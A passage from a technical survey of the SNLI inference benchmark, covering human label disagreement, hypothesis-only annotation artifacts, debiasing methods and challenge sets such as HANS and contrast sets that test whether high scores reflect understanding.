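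√(½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ))

where the sums run over the labels. It is zero if the distributions are identical. Take the parachute pair, on which people divided equally between entailment and neutral. A model that gives entailment 98% and neutral 2% is at a distance of 0.42 from them, and a model that gives 60% and 40% is at a distance of 0.07. Accuracy treats the two models as equally right.

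On the disputed SNLI pairs, giving each label a third of the probability produced an average distance of 0.38. The best fine-tuned model that Nie and colleagues tested reached 0.22, and two separate groups of 100 people were only 0.06 apart. Madaan and colleagues found that the newer Llama and Mistral models come closer to people than the earlier models did, and that larger models come closer than smaller ones. The newer models were still much further from people than people were from one another. Models therefore have room to improve on this measure but almost none on accuracy, and Madaan and colleagues suggest tracking the distance during training.

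The difficulty is that a model's probabilities may express its confidence in the right label rather than the share of readers who would choose it. A model trained to predict the majority of five votes ought to give 94% to the popular label on an 80/20 pair, because that is how often the label wins. The distance measure would penalize this prediction as overconfident, even though it is exactly right for the task the model was trained on. A low distance also doesn't guarantee skill. DistilBERT, a small model with the lowest accuracy of the nine, scored best on the disputed SNLI pairs by another measure of the difference between distributions. Nie and colleagues suggest that its predictions are simply uncertain, with probability spread evenly across the labels.

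For prompted models, the result also depends on how researchers extract the probabilities. Lee and colleagues both read them directly from the model and estimated them from repeated answers. For Stable Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, the average distance on ChaosNLI samples was 0.33 with one method and 0.50 with the other.

Collecting more labels is less expensive than it looks. Nie and colleagues paid at most about five cents per label, so 100 labels for each of SNLI's 9,800 or so test pairs would cost roughly $50,000. But most of that money would be spent on pairs where readers hardly differ. It makes more sense to measure accuracy on the pairs with clear agreement and compare models with the distribution of human labels on the disputed ones, after a check like Weber-Genzel and colleagues' has removed annotation errors. Without that check, a model would earn credit for reproducing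 those errors in the right proportions.

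## Clues to the label in the hypothesis alone

An SNLI label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so nobody should be able to tell it from the hypothesis alone. "The man is sleeping" is true of some photos and false of others. Researchers check this by training a classifier on only the hypotheses and their labels, then scoring it on the test hypotheses. SNLI's workers wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels per premise, so the classifier should do no better than guessing, about 33%. A clearly higher score suggests that the wording of the hypotheses reveals their labels, and that a model trained on complete pairs could get part of its score without comparing the sentences.

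### Scores without the premise

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText to predict SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone. fastText is a simple classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word phrases. It got 67.0% of the test labels right, about twice the 34.3% that comes from always giving the most common label. They called the patterns behind this score "annotation artifacts".

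Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently found the same thing in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their network, a stronger one based on LSTMs, scored 69.0% on SNLI. They also tested it on nine other data sets, and the table gives results for five of the ten.

| Data set | Where the hypotheses came from | Most common label | Hypothesis-only network |
|---|---|---|---|
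| SNLI | workers wrote them to fit a label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | workers wrote them to fit a label | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SICK | rules rewrote captions, then people judged the pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | simplified photo captions, then people judged the pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | templates filled from earlier annotations | 65.4% | 86.6% |

MPE's sentences come from Flickr30k, like SNLI's premises, yet the network did no better on MPE than always guessing the most common label. This suggests that the clues in SNLI come from writing hypotheses to fit a label. But MPE and SICK have only about 10,000 pairs each, which gives a network much less to learn from, and Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend across the ways the datasets were built.

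SPR shows that a model given only the hypothesis can also score well because some hypotheses, such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", can be judged from the meaning of their words. This happens a little in SNLI too. A vague hypothesis such as "People are outdoors" is true of more photos than a detailed one, so a reader with no premise would be right to lean towards entailment.

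Pretrained models predict the label from the hypothesis alone only slightly better than simple models do. BERT reached 70.8% accuracy without the premises in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov, 2021).

These scores change how to interpret the early results. The features of the 2015 word-feature classifier included every word and two-word phrase in the hypothesis. FastText used little else and scored within about 11 points of that classifier's 78.2%.

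### How the instructions led to the clues

Gururangan and colleagues think the workers adopted a few strategies for writing hypotheses quickly, and the words most indicative of each label fit that explanation.

The easy way to write an entailment is to remove detail. A dog becomes an animal, a guitar becomes an instrument, a beach becomes "outdoors", and an exact number becomes "some" or "at least". For a neutral hypothesis, a worker can add something that can't be settled from a photo, such as a purpose, a cause or a description like "tall", "sad" or "favorite". For a contradiction, a worker can deny the scene with "nobody" or "no", or describe an activity that excludes the one in the caption. Sleeping excludes nearly everything people do in photos. The ten contradiction words that Poliak and colleagues list include "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps". They also include "cat", probably because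 so many of the photos show dogs.

Gururangan and colleagues reproduce one set of hypotheses that shows all three patterns. The caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailment generalizes to "at least three people", the neutral hypothesis adds a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and the contradiction uses negation ("not taking money").

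The three answers given for the example about two dogs in the instructions follow the same patterns. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that this example primed the workers to write this way. This is plausible, but they did not test it by collecting hypotheses under different instructions.

The length of a hypothesis is also a clue, because entailments written by removing detail tend to be shorter and neutral hypotheses written by adding a purpose tend to be longer. In SNLI, 60% of entailments have at most seven tokens (words and punctuation marks), while the median neutral hypothesis has nine. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral.

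Explicit negation is the best-known clue, but it is rare. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in the training hypotheses. All of them were in contradictions, but they make up only about 0.3% of the training set. Inserted negation was also rare in Bowman's hand-tagged sample. Most of the 67% must therefore come from many weaker clues.

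### The strength of a single clue

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they had nothing to do with each other:

PMI(word, label) = log( p(word, label) ÷ (p(word) × p(label)) )

Here p(word, label) is the share of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label, and the other two terms are the shares for the word and the label separately. A PMI of zero means no association, and a positive value means that the word and label occur together more often than they would if they were independent.

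Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, give the counts needed for an example, from 133,629 of SNLI's training pairs. "Sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, and 84% of these cases, about 1,467, are contradictions. The calculation is:

- p(sleeping, contradiction) = 1,467 ÷ 133,629 = 0.0110
- p(sleeping) = 1,747 ÷ 133,629 = 0.0131
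- p(contradiction) = about 0.333

The ratio is 0.0110 ÷ (0.0131 × 0.333), or 2.52, and its natural logarithm is 0.92. "Sleeping" appears in contradictions about two and a half times as often as it would by chance.

Plain PMI favours rare words. "Humans" occurs only 128 times, but 95% of the cases are entailments, so its PMI with entailment is 1.05, higher than that of "sleeping". To correct for this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the count of every word with every label. In the example, that lowers "sleeping" to 0.83 and "Humans" to 0.44, a ranking that better reflects how useful each word is to a classifier.

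Even the word "sleeping" adds little accuracy by itself. A classifier that answered contradiction whenever the hypothesis contained the word, and guessed at random otherwise, would gain about two thirds of a percentage point. Proebsting and Poliak trained a simple classifier on only the ten most informative words. On SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label, whereas the same kind of classifier reached 64% with the full vocabulary. The clues are therefore hard to remove, and banning a short list of words would not have prevented them.

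### Easy and hard test pairs

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into easy pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and hard pairs, which it had not. About a third of the pairs were hard. The researchers then trained three of the best models of the time on the ordinary training data and scored them on each part. The last row of the table adds results for BERT from Asael and colleagues. They did not give a score for the easy pairs, so the figure shown is calculated from their other two scores.

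| Model | All test pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN (Gong and colleagues) | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |
| BERT | 90.5% | about 95% | 80.6% |

The three older models scored 21 to 23 points lower on the hard pairs than on the easy ones. Two thirds of DIIN's errors were in the hard third of the test set. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that models rely heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. The Stanford NLP Group now offers the hard pairs for download alongside the corpus.

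The drop probably exaggerates how much the models depended on clues, because doubtful labels are likely to be more common among the hard pairs. If five annotators split three to two and the wording of the hypothesis suggests the minority label, fastText will tend to get the pair wrong, so the pair counts as hard. Careful readers would also get such a pair wrong fairly often.

*Don't Learn, Ground* contains a hint that the hard pairs are also harder for other reasons. In this study, GPT-4o labelled 276 easy and 285 hard hypotheses using computer-generated pictures of the premises in place of the text. It did considerably worse on the hard ones, although it was not fine-tuned on SNLI for the experiment. The study suggests that GPT-4o, too, may use surface clues in the hypotheses, such as negation. That is possible, but the result would be the same if the hard pairs were simply more difficult.

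### Hypotheses written by language models

Proebsting and Poliak collected their word counts to find out whether language models would leave fewer clues than crowd workers. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral 7B the instructions SNLI's workers had received, and asked each for new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels when they checked them by hand. Then they trained BERT on each set of hypotheses without the premises. They published the results in 2024 and added an analysis of social stereotypes in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025).

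| Author of the hypotheses | Labels that held up in the check by hand | BERT trained on the same author's hypotheses | BERT trained on SNLI's hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 92.7% | 72% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 91% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% | 65% |

The model-written hypotheses contain far more clues to the label than the human-written ones. GPT-4's labels were the most accurate in the check, and its hypotheses were also the easiest to label without a premise. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. It contradicts almost any scene on dry land, but its frequent use also makes it a clue to the label. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times.

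The last column suggests that GPT-4's hypotheses share many patterns with the workers'. A classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own. GPT-4 also called people "individuals" in entailments and added purposes in neutral pairs. The roughly 2,500 workers will have had somewhat different habits, which dilutes each clue, while a single model lacks that variety.

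The comparison is a little unfair to the models. Proebsting and Poliak used one prompt, and each request covered one premise, so a model could not follow the advice against reusing a sentence. Better prompts can probably reduce the problem. The result still matters for UnitedSynT5, which was trained partly on model-written hypotheses. Its developers' filters for wrong labels and exact repetition would not catch a phrase that recurs in thousands of different sentences.

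In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent clues from the start. They used GPT-5.2 to write inference problems about Southeast Asian culture, and their prompt banned many of the habits found in SNLI. Contradictions could not rely on a simple "not", neutral hypotheses could not contain "might", and hypotheses for the same premise could differ by at most four words in length. Clues remained, so they trained a word-counting classifier and ran DeBERTa, a strong inference model, on the generated pairs. They kept only the pairs that both got wrong, which in the first round were 492 of 23,712, or 2.07%.

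The share is tiny mostly because the filter is severe. DeBERTa also saw the premises, so some of its correct answers did not rely on clues in the hypothesis alone. Such filtering can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" leaves the word mostly in entailments and neutral pairs, so it becomes a clue to those labels.

### Training models to ignore the clues

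The alternative is to leave the data alone and change the training. Asael and colleagues show what complete removal would involve. By Bayes' rule,

p(label | hypothesis, premise) ∝ p(premise | label, hypothesis) × p(label | hypothesis)

The last factor, the probability of the label given the hypothesis, contains all the information about the label in the hypothesis alone. Asael and colleagues trained a model to estimate the other factor, the probability of the premise given a hypothesis and a label, and set the last one to ⅓ for every label so that hypothesis-only clues had no influence. With BART, a pretrained model that can generate text, this removed the gap between the full test set and the hard pairs, with scores of 70.8% on the full set and 73.2% on the hard pairs. But accuracy was lower on both than with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, which scored 90.8% and 81.0%. Predicting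 a whole sentence is much harder than choosing one of three labels.

Milder methods cost less. In product-of-experts training, a model learns in combination with a hypothesis-only classifier, so it gains little from the clues that the classifier already covers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* uses the name for a simpler scheme, which gives each training pair the weight

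w = 1 ÷ (cλ + ε), where cλ is the classifier's confidence in its top label raised to the power λ

with λ = 1.5 and ε a small constant. A pair on which the classifier is 95% confident gets a weight of about 1.1, and one on which it is 40% confident gets about 4. The model therefore learns mainly from pairs whose hypotheses give little away.

With ELECTRA-small, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of test pairs on which the model gave the same answer as the hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. Only the lower figure is compatible with the reported agreement, because models with accuracies of 89.1% and 57.7% would both be right on at least 46.8% of the pairs. Models with accuracies of 89.1% and 45.8% and unrelated errors would agree on about 44%, so little trace of the classifier's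 bias was left. But a classifier with 45.8% accuracy misses most of the clues that other classifiers find in SNLI, so the experiment provides little evidence about those.

Román Jaimes changed the data instead. He listed the two-word phrases that best predict the label, sampled training pairs that contain them, and had GPT-5 mini make a small edit to each premise that changes the label while the hypothesis stays the same. In one example, the hypothesis is "The boys are outside", and the edit moves two boys on a trampoline indoors, which turns an entailment into a contradiction. Each phrase then occurs with two different labels, so it no longer predicts either one. He kept only the edits that GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash unanimously approved. For each round of training, he mixed 14,631 original pairs and their edited versions with 29,262 random pairs from SNLI to preserve the model's performance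 on the ordinary task.

He scored ELECTRA-small on 468 validation pairs and their edited versions, and counted a success only when the model got both versions right. Training on edited pairs raised the success rate from 63.5% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell by a point, to 88.4%. The gain is large and the loss in accuracy small, but the same procedure produced the training and test edits, so some of the improvement may come from learning how GPT-5 mini tends to rewrite a premise.

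### Whether models depend on the clues

A hypothesis-only classifier has to rely on the clues, but a model that sees both sentences does not have to. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to a person learning from exercises that allow cheating. A person who sees only half of each exercise has to cheat, but one who sees the full exercise may still learn to do it properly.

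One study tested RoBERTa-base, which scored 91% on SNLI with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. The researchers picked test pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain clues. They then rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label, making 50 edits for each of the six possible label changes. A model that followed only the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and get every edited pair wrong.

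| Label before the edit | Label after the edit | RoBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | neutral | 76% |
| entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| neutral | entailment | 42% |
| neutral | contradiction | 78% |
| contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| contradiction | neutral | 78% |

RoBERTa averaged 73%, so it clearly used the premises. The word-counting model, which was also given both sentences, scored 16%. Part of RoBERTa's drop from 91% must come from doubtful labels, because the two authors agreed on only about 85% of the edited pairs (a kappa of 0.78).

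Srikanth and Rudinger describe accuracy as consistently above 70%, which holds for five of the six changes. In the sixth, the hypothesis had the added detail typical of neutral pairs and the new premise confirmed that detail. RoBERTa's accuracy there was only 42%. A model that had learned to associate extra detail with the neutral label would keep predicting neutral in these cases.

*Don't Learn, Ground* gives more evidence that fine-tuned models learn which wordings go with which labels. Given uninformative premises, a RoBERTa model still scored 23.3 points higher on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, where it fell below chance. But Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, warn against reading too much into tests that remove part of the input. A model may behave differently on such input because its training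 included nothing similar, and relying on these clues when the premise is useless is different from ignoring a useful premise.

Their own test replaces the premise with one from another pair. Two unrelated sentences should be neutral, so a model that answered entailment or contradiction for the original pair should change its answer. They ran the test on MultiNLI, two other inference data sets and several other tasks, and found that models' reliance on one part of the input varied a lot between data sets. With more worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 became more accurate but changed its answer less often. The test would not work on SNLI without changes, because SNLI's one-photo rule often makes unrelated sentences a contradiction.

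The hypothesis-only test can also miss clues to the label. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI to show this. They made three copies of every pair, one for each label, and replaced the premise in each copy with the name of its label. Each hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, so no hypothesis-only classifier can beat chance. A model that is also given the premise can score 100% by copying the label from it, without understanding the hypothesis.

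Feng et al. (2019) gave BERT the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise from each SNLI pair. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, so BERT solved 15% of the pairs it had previously missed. It correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" as a contradiction when given the premise's last noun, "camera". People who face a camera in SNLI's captions are usually smiling. The hard pairs therefore contain clues too, and a high score on them does not prove that a model has avoided shortcuts.

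### How much of a 93% score the clues can explain

A model that never reads the premise can label about 70% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. A model with 93% accuracy must therefore use something other than the hypothesis to label at least 23% of the pairs, or about 2,260. The true number is higher, because the model also gets a few pairs wrong that a hypothesis-only classifier gets right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies this kind of test to models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, recommends reporting these errors for the same reason.

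On the easy pairs, the score alone cannot show whether a model used the premise or relied on clues in the hypothesis, since both lead to the same label. But a model that scores 93.1% overall must get at least 79% of the hard pairs right. Even if it gets every easy pair right, those make up only 67% of the test set, so the other 26.1 points must come from the hard third. BERT without the premises gets 32% of the hard pairs right.

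A more realistic guess is that such a model gets about 97% of the easy pairs right and therefore 85% of the hard ones. If its accuracy on the hard pairs approximates its score without clues from the hypothesis, those clues add about eight points. That estimate is probably too high, because some of the hard pairs have doubtful labels, but it also leaves out clues in the premise, like those in Feng and colleagues' one-word experiment.

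Clues in the hypothesis explain much of the 78% accuracy that a word-counting classifier reached in 2015, but only a small part of the 15-point improvement since then. Hypothesis-only accuracy rose from 67% with fastText to about 71% with BERT. Between DIIN and BERT, accuracy on the whole test set rose by four points, and roughly two thirds of that gain came from the hard pairs.

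## What a high score does and does not show about understanding

Anyone who takes a 93% score on SNLI as a sign that a model understands simple English sentences relies on an argument of this form:

1. The model labels SNLI pairs correctly.
2. Labelling them correctly requires grasping what the sentences mean.
3. The ability carries over to other sentences of the same kind.
4. Therefore the model understands such sentences.

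Fine-tuned models satisfy the first premise, apart from an error rate of about 7% and some doubtful labels. The other two premises are about how models behave. Researchers have tested both, often with challenge sets, which are new pairs built so that a model relying on a particular shortcut will fail.

### Whether a correct label requires a grasp of meaning

A classifier that never sees the premise can label about 70% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, so a correct label does not always require comparing the two sentences. A model that scores 93% must use the premise too, but it could do so crudely, for example by checking whether the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. This check is often right, as when it predicts that "The banker near the judge saw the actor" entails "The banker saw the actor". It fails when the same words describe a different event, as when "The doctors visited the lawyer"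 is paired with "The lawyer visited the doctors".

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It tests whether models use any of three versions of a shortcut, which is to predict entailment when all the words in the hypothesis also appear in the premise.

| Shortcut | What the model would assume | A pair on which it fails |
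|---|---|---|
| lexical overlap | a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| subsequence | a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| constituent | a premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

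McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing scores 50%. It combines contradiction and neutral because the line between them was often unclear. For example, "the judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but doesn't rule it out.

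"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested four models trained on MultiNLI, not SNLI. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's test. The paper then used HANS, a test set designed to detect reliance on three shortcuts, which are lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent. BERT got at least 95% of the entailment pairs right for each shortcut, but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailment pairs, respectively. It got none of the non-entailment pairs right when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. Decomposable attention and ESIM got no more than 3% of the non-entailment pairs right.

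The training data explains much of this. Among MultiNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailments and 261 non-entailments, so the shortcut of predicting entailment is right for 89% of them. They expect any crowd-written inference corpus to have a similar imbalance. They did not count SNLI's pairs, but some early SNLI models made this kind of mistake, such as judging that "A man bit a dog" followed from a premise in which the dog bit the man.

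McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data, about 8% of MultiNLI's size, and retrained the models. BERT got nearly every HANS pair right, while its MultiNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. This weakens the second premise more than the original low scores do, because the two versions of BERT score almost the same on the ordinary test, yet only one treats word overlap as entailment.

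The retrained BERT still did not read carefully in every case, however. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the extra training data and tested BERT on those, it correctly labeled 84% of one unfamiliar group with relative clauses, but none of the pairs like "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the right label is entailment. The extra data still contained many passive sentences that did not entail their hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned to label passives as non-entailment.

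HANS is hard for some people too. Crowd workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues had rejected more than half of them for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers made about as many mistakes on entailment pairs as on non-entailment pairs, whereas nearly all of BERT's mistakes were on non-entailment pairs. People's mistakes evidently come from something other than the shortcut BERT follows.

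### Whether the ability carries over to nearby sentences

The third premise is easiest to test with sentences that barely differ from SNLI's own. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase. "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", a contradiction. "A little girl is very sad" became "A little girl is very unhappy", an entailment. Every new word already occurred in SNLI's training data. Three crowd workers checked each pair, and 8,193 pairs remained after this check. The estimated human score was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% for SNLI by the same method.

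Three networks trained on SNLI scored far lower on Glockner and colleagues' new sentence pairs than on the SNLI test set. Decomposable attention fell from 84.7% to 51.9%, ESIM from 87.9% to 65.6%, and a model that encodes each sentence separately from 86.0% to 62.2%. A system that always answered "contradiction" would have scored 87% on the new pairs, because 7,164 of them are contradictions. The networks did well on synonyms, where the correct label is entailment, but Glockner and colleagues suspect that they were responding to the words the two sentences share in these cases too.

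The networks' accuracy varied with the word pair. ESIM got 96.1% of the colour swaps right but only 3.3% of the planet swaps. The table shows ESIM's accuracy by the number of contradictions in the training data that had the original word in the premise and its replacement in the hypothesis.

| Training contradictions with the same two words | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
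| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

A person can tell that a man with a saxophone is not a man with a harp without having seen that pair of instruments before, but ESIM mostly needed to have seen the pair. KIM, an extension of ESIM that also receives word relations from the WordNet database, reached 83.5%, so the other networks mainly lacked knowledge of words. Pretraining on large amounts of text supplies much of that knowledge, and the result may therefore not hold for later models.

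Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a general method for testing this kind of transfer. Experts take an item from an existing test set and make small changes that usually change the right answer. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model counts as consistent only if it gets all of them right. The experts do not look at any model's answers while editing, so that the new items do not just target one model's weaknesses.

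Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets, which consist of edited test items, for ten data sets, not including SNLI. The best or nearly best models of the time scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the data sets, without answering items they had written, and scored between 0.4 and 6.8 points lower. The edited items were therefore not much harder for careful people.

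BERT correctly classified 93.8% of the original film reviews as positive or negative, and 84.2% of the edited ones. It was consistent, meaning right on both versions, for 77.8% of the pairs. The remaining 22.2% is almost exactly the sum of its two error rates, 6.2% and 15.8%, so it hardly ever got both versions wrong. Because each edit reversed the verdict, BERT must have given the same answer to both versions of about one review in five.

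High test scores can hide a larger failure than that. A program that analyses sentence structure scored 95.7% on a standard English test but was consistent on only 17.3% of Gardner and colleagues' sets. Their pairs include "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency", where the "with" phrase describes the talks in the first sentence and the demanding in the second. The program nearly always attached the phrase to the same word, whatever the phrase meant.

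For SNLI, the closest equivalents are two sets of premises edited to change the label, one by Srikanth and Rudinger and the other by Román Jaimes. Models scored well below their ordinary accuracy on both.

### Rewriting a pair without changing its label

Most of these tests change the right answer or remove a shortcut that worked in training. A model that fails them may understand the original sentences but struggle with the unusual ones. Zgreabăn and colleagues therefore designed MERGE to be as favorable to models as possible. It replaces a word that occurs in both sentences with the same new word in each. For example, "girl" might become "woman" in both sentences. The label, the grammar and the amount of overlap between the sentences stay the same.

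Zgreabăn and colleagues used pretrained language models to generate replacement words. They kept a word only if a model gave it at least as high a probability in that position as the original word, it belonged to the same word class, and it suited both sentences. For each of 2,222 pairs in SNLI's test set, they sampled 20 variants for each word class they could replace. One of the researchers checked 100 SNLI variants by hand. All 100 preserved the original reasoning, and 91 were also fluent enough to pass.

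Models scored about as well on single variants as on the original pairs. Zgreabăn and colleagues also counted a pair as solved only if the model got at least a set share of its variants right. Most models matched their original accuracy only when the required share was around half. When it was 60% or more, accuracy was significantly lower, and it fell most steeply for the two prompted models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2. Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that models generalise poorly even to minimal changes.

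The figure of one half sounds worse than it is. Suppose a model labels every variant correctly for 85% of pairs, gets every variant wrong for 5%, and is unstable on the remaining 10%, where its success rate is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Its original accuracy would be 90%, since it would get half of the unstable pairs right on a single attempt. It would also solve 90% of pairs if solving a pair meant labelling at least half of its variants correctly, so its threshold is one half even though it is stable on 90% of pairs. Any model with a few unstable pairs will tend to have a threshold of about half. The size of the drop at stricter thresholds is more informative. Zgreabăn and colleagues also found that models got 97% of the variants right for pairs they had originally labelled correctly.

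Aluguvelly also kept the labels but made the sentences informal. One version replaced words with slang, such as "homie" for "friend". Another replaced content words with emoji, about three per pair. A third added a filler such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the end of the hypothesis. A final version combined all three changes. The table shows accuracy on SNLI's development set.

| Model | Original | Slang | Emoji | Filler | All three |
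|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.12% | 92.80% | 85.12% | 89.77% | 82.14% |
| ELECTRA-small, fine-tuned | 89.07% | 87.97% | 80.93% | 80.19% | 75.88% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 87.90% | 87.33% | 83.01% | 86.26% | 81.59% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 66.65% | 66.22% | 62.99% | 63.55% | 61.54% |

When all three changes are present, RoBERTa's five-point lead over GPT-4o-mini shrinks to half a point, which is not statistically significant. A fine-tuned model's advantage on SNLI therefore depends partly on the text looking like SNLI.

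The losses have different causes, which affects what they show about understanding. ELECTRA's vocabulary has no emoji, so the step that splits text into tokens turned most of them into a marker for unknown text. The network never received those words, which is closer to unreadable input than to a failure of comprehension. RoBERTa lost just as much. It can represent emoji, but only as strings of fragments that mean little to it.

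Errors on filler words are harder to excuse because the words were in both models' vocabularies, although they did not appear in either model's inference data. Given a premise about two boys from opposing teams playing football and the hypothesis "boys play football deadass", ELECTRA answered contradiction. Adding fillers wrongly changed many of its answers from entailment to contradiction, as if the fillers affected the meaning.

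Little of the loss seems to come from the ambiguity of emoji, although "man", "boy" and "guy" all become the same picture. When Aluguvelly turned the emoji back into words before the text reached RoBERTa, without any retraining, accuracy rose from 85.12% to 92.70%, even though the procedure recovered the exact original word only 73% of the time. At most about half a point of the loss can come from the ambiguity. With this repair and training on informal copies of SNLI pairs, RoBERTa reached 92.88% on text with all three changes.

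### Larger models and less common sentences

Researchers have continued to test language models on HANS. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) used 3,000 of its pairs for each of the three shortcuts. Madaan and colleagues' models did poorly on HANS without worked examples, but they also did poorly on SNLI, so this is weak evidence that they relied on any particular shortcut. Published scores for the leading models of 2026 on HANS or on Glockner and colleagues' pairs are hard to find.

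Some evidence suggests that shared wording still affects a large model's accuracy. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, using step-by-step reasoning, on inference pairs that contained metaphors. The model tended to be less accurate when the sentences were longer and shared fewer words. The study suggests that this overlap may explain the model's strong results on metaphors. However, long pairs with little shared wording may also be harder, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

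Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested inferences that almost everyone finds obvious. For example, "Mike allegedly worked all night" does not entail that he did, and "Susan made a dress for Jill" leaves open whether the dress was long. Crowd workers answered 97.55% of a sample correctly. GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got many of these pairs wrong, while GPT-4, tested in its March and June 2023 versions, did clearly better.

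| What changes between premise and hypothesis | Right label | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "someone" or "something" replaces a noun phrase | entailment | 84% | 100% |
| the hypothesis adds a detail | neutral | 88% | at most 56% |
| the hypothesis drops a word such as "allegedly" | neutral | 70% | at most 38% |

The other two rows suggest that the June version's 100% mostly reflects a greater tendency to answer "entailment", rather than complete mastery of one kind of inference. Each of Basmov and colleagues' groups has a single right label, so a model can score high on one group by favouring that label. SNLI's labels are balanced, so favouring one of them would not produce a high overall score.

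Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested whether models understand meaning that comes from a sentence's pattern rather than its individual words. "He hammered the metal flat" means that the hammering made the metal flat, but no single word in the sentence means this. English speakers know it from the pattern, which linguists call a construction. The first experiment has 435 inference problems about eight common constructions, with fairly unusual words filling each construction.

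A second experiment has 99 problems that use sentences with the same form but a different meaning. "I bought the apples fresh" follows the pattern of the hammering sentence, but buying the apples did not make them fresh.

| Model, without worked examples | Common constructions | Look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| o1-preview | 90% | 46% |
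| People | 90% | 83% |

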